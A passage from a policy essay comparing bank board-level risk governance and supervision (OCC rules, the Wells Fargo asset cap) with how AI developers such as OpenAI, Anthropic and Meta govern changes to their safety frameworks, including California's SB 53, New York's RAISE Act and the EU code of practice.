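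Neither state's published conditions require a risk officer whom directors appoint and pay. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, has no publicly known protection of this kind. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. At a large US bank, breaking up the independent risk unit would almost certainly be a significant change to the risk governance framework, so the directors or their risk committee would have to approve it first.

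Some critics doubt that the foundation will ever use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did once remove the chief executive, but he returned within a week.

### The five days in November 2023

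On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors. The four did not need anyone else's permission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

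Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it three days after voting for the dismissal as a director. On 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

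The directors had the legal power to overrule management, but couldn't make their decision last. If the employees had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Directors at any AI developer will probably remember this when they consider opposing a popular chief executive.

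The directors also appear to have been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, a month before the company published the first version of its safety framework, so the dismissal doesn't show that a board can't protect such a framework. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, found that the directors had acted within their authority and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Safety may still have played some part, since Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

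Refusing an edit to the framework is also a much smaller act than dismissing a chief executive. If the directors vote against a weaker version, the old text stays in force and nobody loses their job. Some employees might be pleased. The directors of 2023 had to persuade staff and investors to accept a dramatic change, which a board that keeps the existing framework would not need to do.

### A founder with most of the votes

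Meta develops its models inside a public company that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls. He is both its chair and its chief executive. He owns roughly 14% of the company, almost all of it in shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If he held all the ten-vote shares, his part of the vote would be

10 × 14 ÷ (10 × 14 + 86) ≈ 62%,

which is close to the actual figure.

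Most of Meta's directors are independent in the stock exchange's sense, since they don't work for the company. But Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder vote, so he alone can decide whether they keep their seats at the next annual election. If Meta's safety framework required board approval, the directors could refuse a change he wanted, but he could then replace them with people who would accept it. No trust or foundation chooses most of Meta's directors. Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the shareholder vote, but they can't use it to pick most of the board.

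For privacy risks, Meta has already had to adopt something close to the bank arrangement. In a 2019 settlement over privacy violations, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company, then called Facebook, to set up an independent privacy committee of its board. The committee had to approve the officers in charge of the privacy programme, and only it could remove them. An outside assessor was to report to the committee every quarter.

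Meta could use the same arrangement for dangerous AI capabilities, but the framework it published in 2025 leaves decisions about a dangerous model to a leadership team. The example of the privacy committee suggests that a company controlled by its founder can still have a risk officer whom the founder can't dismiss, although Facebook accepted one only as part of a settlement that included a $5 billion penalty.

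### Three lines of defence

Banks usually describe their division of labour as three lines of defence. The people who take risks manage them first, a separate risk unit challenges those people, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) proposed that AI developers adopt the same model. Research and product teams would be responsible for the risks of what they build, risk and compliance specialists would support and challenge them, and internal auditors would tell the board whether the arrangement worked. Schuett argued that this would expose gaps, such as a danger that each team assumes another is handling.

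*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* similarly recommends that one person be responsible for each risk, that the board oversee how senior managers deal with it, and that an independent audit function, shielded from peer pressure, be able to challenge their decisions.

Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, also from 2023, focuses on the auditors. Executives can mislead a board without lying by giving it a summary that leaves out doubts. Auditors who report to the board could give it a more accurate picture of the risks and of how well the safeguards work, and could also take reports from whistleblowers. At an AI developer, an auditor might pick ten release decisions and check whether the tests took place before the release, whether anyone changed a test after seeing the first results, and whether staff objections reached the people who decided.

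Schuett acknowledged that audits slow things down, that senior managers can win the auditors over, and that an auditor who doesn't understand a safeguard won't notice if it is useless. Credit Suisse's credit risk department was independent of the traders but still accommodated their client. A developer could create all three lines of defense on paper and get the same result.

Experts support the idea, at least in principle. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. The 50 proposed practices included a chief risk officer, a risk committee of the board, and an internal audit team independent of senior management. On average, respondents agreed with all 50. This result is less informative than it might be, because agreeing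 with a practice in a survey doesn't commit anyone to adopting it. Support was strongest, at 98%, for measures such as testing for dangerous capabilities and having outsiders audit models.

Developers' written frameworks are patchier. But Stelling and colleagues gave a combination of the best practices a governance score of 75%, which suggests that developers could improve them a lot by copying one another.

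Anthropic's regular internal reviews and the yearly outside check of its procedures form part of an audit function, but its policy does not require either set of reviewers to report to the board. OpenAI agreed in a memorandum with California to set up an Audit and Risk Committee of independent directors. Internal auditors who examine model safety would fit naturally under such a committee, though the memorandum does not require the committee to have any.

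### Would directors understand what they approve?

Suppose executives ask the board to let an hour-long automated attack on a model's safeguards replace a week of testing by skilled people. Most directors would not know whether the new test was better. They would probably ask the executives, who would say it was. On this view, board approval delays the decision without adding independent judgment, and may even make things worse by letting executives share the blame.

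The HBOS board's vote without a recorded debate gives the objection some weight. Appointing experts would not fully solve the problem, since US banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before 2008. Directors need to understand the subject and have a reason to care about the people who would bear the harm.

A small specialist committee can help with the first problem. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, has chaired OpenAI's safety committee. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined it in September 2026. He used to work at OpenAI and was one of Anthropic's original trustees. Both would be hard to persuade that an hour-long attack tests a model as well as a week-long one.

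Christiano also seems willing to disagree with executives. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these numbers expressed a subjective belief. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Having put this in writing, he will find it hard to approve a board paper that calls the risk negligible.

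Few people have this expertise, and most of them have worked for a leading developer, hope to, or have friends who do. A committee of specialists may therefore share the industry's assumptions about what is normal. It also can't fully replace the rest of the board, because how much risk to accept is not a technical question. A director with no background in machine learning can still ask whether the old test gives the same result as the new one, and who in the company disagrees.

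Outside reviewers can answer questions that directors can't. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The four organisations work under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. METR has already worked out how close Anthropic was to its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's directors could not have learned this from the company's own estimate that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

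Anthropic has strict rules about who can review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, the reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust has to approve the choice. But the directors could have a report for 37 days before they see an independent opinion of it, because reviewers may receive it up to a week after the directors do, and Anthropic then asks for their comments within 30 days.

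In most cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will have made their decision by then. Anthropic intends to work towards completing outside reviews before the board and the trust look at a report, and may require this later. Until then, when a report needs their votes, the directors and trustees could refuse to vote until the reviewers have finished.

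## Who would enforce a board-owned AI framework?

If an AI developer's directors and executives agreed to weaken its safety framework, no US law would let an authority veto the change. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and New York will be able to from January 2027, but a company that rewrites the framework first may not be in violation. The European Commission can go further and demand that a developer add safeguards to a dangerous model or withdraw it. Bank directors answer to supervisors who can demand a plan, go to court and stop a bank from growing, as the Federal Reserve did to Wells Fargo for more than seven years. In 2026, however, US bank regulators made it harder for their own examiners to object to poor governance that does not yet threaten a bank's finances.

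### From a failed standard to a public order

The OCC's heightened standards, which call for a board-approved risk appetite statement, are guidelines issued under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. That section lets the OCC issue safety standards as regulations or as guidelines. If a bank fails to meet a regulation, the OCC must make it submit a plan to fix the problem, but if the standard is a guideline, the OCC can decide whether to ask for a plan. The OCC chose guidelines in 2014 partly so that it could consider what a bank was already doing to correct itself.

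Suppose the executives of a very large bank raise the loss limit in its risk appetite statement from $1 billion to $1.1 billion without asking the directors, and an examiner finds out. The OCC can then take these steps:

1. It sends a notice of deficiency, and the bank has 30 days to submit a plan.
2. If the plan is unacceptable, or the bank doesn't carry it out, the OCC gives notice that it intends to issue an order. The bank has 14 days to respond.
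3. It issues the order, which is public.
4. If the bank disobeys, the OCC can go to federal court or impose fines.

The OCC can also issue the order without the second step. The bank can then appeal, and the OCC has 60 days to decide. Section 39 allows the OCC to freeze the growth of a bank that has not produced or followed an acceptable plan.

Outsiders would probably never hear about the early enforcement steps. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the manual its staff follow, classifies a notice of deficiency as an informal action. The OCC does not usually publish informal actions and generally forbids banks to disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often it has enforced the requirement for board approval.

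If the board itself had approved a reckless limit of $5 billion, it would have met the standard on board approval, but the OCC could still object that the limit endangered the bank. When a bank defies a formal order, the OCC can consider action against its board or management as well as the bank.

### Wells Fargo's growth cap

On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. Schroeder and Anand (2025) put the cap at $1.95 trillion in *Fed lifts Wells Fargo’s asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal*. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank would also replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year, according to the original announcement, cited in a letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats.

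To have the cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements. According to Wells Fargo (2025), the conditions included wide-ranging requirements to support its board's effectiveness. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025 after deciding that the bank had met all the conditions. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), which called the punishment unprecedented, reported that the Federal Reserve relied on the outside reviews and its own assessment of the bank's governance. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr credited management, "strong board oversight, and strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

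Delay hurt Wells Fargo because the cap kept the bank from growing until its governance improved, whereas Archegos lost nothing by delaying at Credit Suisse. The Federal Reserve also did not have to work out how much risk Wells Fargo should take, only whether its directors were now capable of overseeing that decision.

Wells Fargo is a single case, which limits it as evidence. The bank also got a new chief executive in 2019 and was working through orders from other regulators, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cap. And the cap repaired governance only after the abuses had occurred.

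For an AI developer, the equivalent of the cap might be a ban on releasing more capable models until the directors had repaired their oversight. Seven years would be a very long time in AI, but the length of a ban matters less than who has to act to end it. Because the ban would last until the directors fixed the problem, the developer would have a strong reason to act quickly.

### What the August 2026 rule leaves

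On 27 August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that limits when examiners can formally criticise a bank. It took effect on 2 November. The agencies explain in the Federal Register (2026) that examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about "policies, process, documentation, and other nonfinancial risks".

Board approval is a matter of process, so enforcing it depends on the tools that examiners have left. A "matter requiring attention" is a formal criticism that examiners present to the board and that the bank must act on. A "supervisory observation" is closer to advice.

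| Tool | What the examiner has to show | Must the bank act? | Is a missing board vote enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cease-and-desist order for an unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to harm them or to threaten the deposit insurance fund | Yes | Almost never by itself |
| Matter requiring attention | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause such harm in foreseeable conditions, or has already harmed the bank's finances; or a violation of banking law | Yes | Only if the harm is foreseeable |
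| Supervisory observation | A weakness | No | Yes |
| Notice of deficiency under section 39 | Failure to meet a safety standard | Yes, it must submit a plan | Legally yes, if the OCC chooses to use it |

The agencies do not count a departure from guidelines as a violation of law, so an examiner can't issue a matter requiring attention over a missing board vote on that ground. The examiner could make a supervisory observation instead, but the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) lets the bank decide whether to act on it and does not require the bank to present it to the board. Examiners cannot track what the bank does in response, or escalate an observation merely because the bank has ignored it several times. So if an examiner observed that executives had bypassed the directors, the executives would not have to tell the directors, though the examiner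 could still mention it to the directors informally.

Section 39 remains in force. The agencies describe its standards as distinct from unsafe or unsound practices, and the OCC's manual suggests a notice of deficiency for serious failures of risk management at a large or complex bank, even if they would not justify a matter requiring attention. A single missed board vote probably isn't serious enough, but a year in which executives changed the risk appetite on their own might be. The duty to get the board's approval therefore still has legal force, but enforcing it depends on an agency that has announced other priorities. The OCC (2025) proposal would also exempt most of the banks now covered.

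Supporters of the change told the agencies that a large share of examiners' findings had nothing to do with financial risk and that bank staff spent more and more time responding to them. The OCC expects the 986 institutions it supervises to save over $100 million a year, or roughly $100,000 each. It concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to an institution's failure, but it thinks this is unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the biggest dangers. Opponents replied that once harm is likely it is often too late to prevent it, and that weak policies are an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this did not match their experience.

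They also argue that the new standard would have let examiners act at Silicon Valley Bank, since a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. That seems right about 2022, but the bank had bought most of its long-term bonds by then and had repeatedly exceeded its own limits. An examiner can criticise a breach just by comparing the bank's figures with its limits. Showing that the breach could foreseeably cause material harm also requires a convincing forecast, which would have been much harder to make in early 2021, when rates were near zero.

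Wells Fargo is a difficult case for the rule too. The first fines for the unwanted accounts, in 2016, totalled $185 million, while the bank earned about $22 billion that year. An examiner who had noticed the accounts a year earlier would have struggled to show material harm to the bank's finances. The two agencies have also said they will not issue matters requiring attention for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because another agency is responsible for those. The rule does, however, set a lower bar for "material" at riskier banks and let examiners look at individual business lines there.

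The Federal Reserve, which imposed the cap, did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). The OCC (2026) has also deleted its manual's appendix on banks with persistent weaknesses, which listed growth restrictions among the possible remedies. In October the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat asked regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

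An AI regulator could not sensibly borrow the new test for unsafe practices. It asks whether harm to the bank is likely, whereas a dangerous model mostly threatens other people, with a low probability of enormous harm. Take the developer in the earlier example, whose board tolerated 0.001 added catastrophes a year and whose models were running at 0.005. Even after ten years the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

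1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Few people would call that likely, so a regulator bound by such a test could let the company exceed its own board's limit fivefold for a decade without objecting. The test for matters requiring attention would suit AI better, because the agencies say a reasonably foreseeable outcome need not be the most likely one.

### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, how it revises the framework, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow it. Developers must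 review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text and a justification.

SB 53 does not require the board to approve the framework or any change to it. But the company must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a company ignores its framework or misleads the public about following it. But the law sets no standard for how a company must justify a change to its framework. A company could comply by writing that it relaxed a threshold to keep up with its competitors.

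The company also has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version. Executives could relax a test on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the company has to follow the published text until it publishes another one, though the 30-day allowance suggests that it doesn't. The company would at least have to publish a report when it released the model, including a summary of its risk assessments, so an attentive reader might notice the change.

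A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law or differ from it. Two months later, it removed the voluntary policy's unilateral promise to pause.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law and, like that law, gives the board no role. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Unlike California's law, the act also creates an office to assess large developers and report on them every year. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises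 New York's state-chartered banks, so its staff will have colleagues who know how to recognize a breached risk limit.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company could not have escaped that ban by editing its framework, but the amendments removed the ban.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one accepted way of doing so. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

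Under that chapter, a developer records in a changelog how and why it has changed its framework, and gives the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming a change. It also has to assign oversight of systemic risk to its board in its supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body. This oversight requirement comes closest to a bank's arrangement, but the code does not require the board to vote to approve the framework.

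The code does give the AI Office a standard for judging a weaker framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that combines the demands of the code and SB 53, quotes the commitment that signatories adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, a term the code defines as going beyond best practice. A developer whose new framework was much weaker than its competitors' would have to explain why. But if all developers weakened their frameworks together, the standard might fall too.

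One of the code's rules also loosens as the industry advances. METR's template requires robust protection against theft only for models at least as capable as those anyone can download. This makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But each time somebody releases a better model for download, more of a developer's models fall outside the rule without any executive, director or official deciding that they should.

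METR adds that it does not believe its template reduces risks to acceptable levels, and does not think it would recommend the template if the law did not require such a document.

| | Must the board approve changes? | What must the company disclose? | Who can object? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | New text and a justification, within 30 days of a material change | The attorney general, if the company breaks the law or its own framework | $1 million per violation |
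| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | Much the same as in California | The attorney general; a new state office can assess developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code and AI Act | No, but the board or a similar body must oversee risk | A changelog, and the full text to the AI Office within five business days | The Commission, which can demand safeguards or a model's withdrawal | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

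For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine is $1.5 billion, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue. A fine as small as California's deters such a company mainly through embarrassment. The European Commission has been able to impose its fines only since August 2026, so there is very little evidence of how it will use them.

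Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which was law on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A power to block models would bind directors as well as executives, because it would apply regardless of the company's framework.

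### What could stand in for a supervisor?

Until an authority has such a power, a developer could bind itself in other ways, which differ mostly in whether they still work when the directors agree with the executives.

| Arrangement | If executives act alone | If the board agrees with them |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval and nothing else | Stops the change | No effect |
| Notice to an authority before a change | Exposes the change | Exposes the change |
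| Waiting period | Delays the change | Delays it, unless the board can waive the wait |
| Consent of an outside trust | Stops the change unless the trust agrees | Stops the change unless the trust agrees |
| Charter term on how the framework can change | Stops the change | Stops it unless shareholders amend the charter |

Prior notice is the weakest option and the easiest to adopt. All the existing duties to tell an authority about a change, including Australia's rule for banks, apply only after the company has made it. If a developer told California's attorney general 30 days beforehand, the office could not block the change, but it could ask whether the board had voted and why the old text no longer worked. Those questions would mainly deter executives from changing the framework without the directors' knowledge, since directors who had already voted for the change could simply reply and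 go ahead.

A waiting period gives other people time to react. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under it. A 60-day wait would have postponed the change until 13 July. In the meantime, Anthropic could have met the old standard or held the model back, and staff, customers and outside researchers could have argued about insider theft before the change took effect. The wait should apply only to changes that loosen the framework. Some changes will loosen one part and tighten another, so someone other than the proposer has to decide whether the wait applies.

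The weakness is that a board can usually repeal its own rules. If the directors can abolish the waiting period and loosen the framework the next day, the waiting period restrains only the executives. The company could also require a wait before the waiting period itself is repealed, but a determined board might still ignore that rule unless somebody could enforce it.

Giving Anthropic's trust a veto over changes to the framework, instead of a right to be consulted, would take a fairly small edit to the text but would give the trust much more power. The veto would bind the board only if the trustees did not depend on the directors for their seats and learned of proposals early enough to get advice. Cautious trustees could also block a good revision, or keep an obsolete threshold for fear of being blamed for changing it. Requiring them to give written reasons within, say, 30 days would reduce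 that risk.

Charter terms are the hardest to undo. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, whose directors generally cannot amend the charter without a shareholder vote. Capability thresholds need updating too often to put in the charter, but a rule about who may change them would fit well there. Such a rule might require a board vote, the trust's consent and 60 days' notice before any threshold is loosened.

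Shareholders are an odd choice to protect public safety, however, because they profit when a model is released, and at Anthropic the founders can outvote other shareholders on most matters. A charter term protects the public from the board only if amending it also requires the consent of someone who doesn't profit from releases, such as the trust. Enforcement has the same problem, because shareholders can sue directors who ignore the charter but the people a dangerous model might hurt generally can't.

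SB 53 offers a partial way around this. It requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, including any provisions on governance and on how the framework is revised. If a framework said that only the board could loosen it, after 60 days' notice, executives who loosened it on their own would arguably put the company in breach of state law, and California's attorney general could enforce the rule the company had chosen for itself. Directors could still drop the rule, but they would have to give the 60 days' notice and do so publicly.

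The penalty would still be only $1 million per violation. A developer that wanted a stronger deterrent could borrow from the Wells Fargo order and bar itself from releasing a more capable model if anyone loosens the framework without the required consent. The ban would last until the company had restored the old text and an outside reviewer had confirmed the change.
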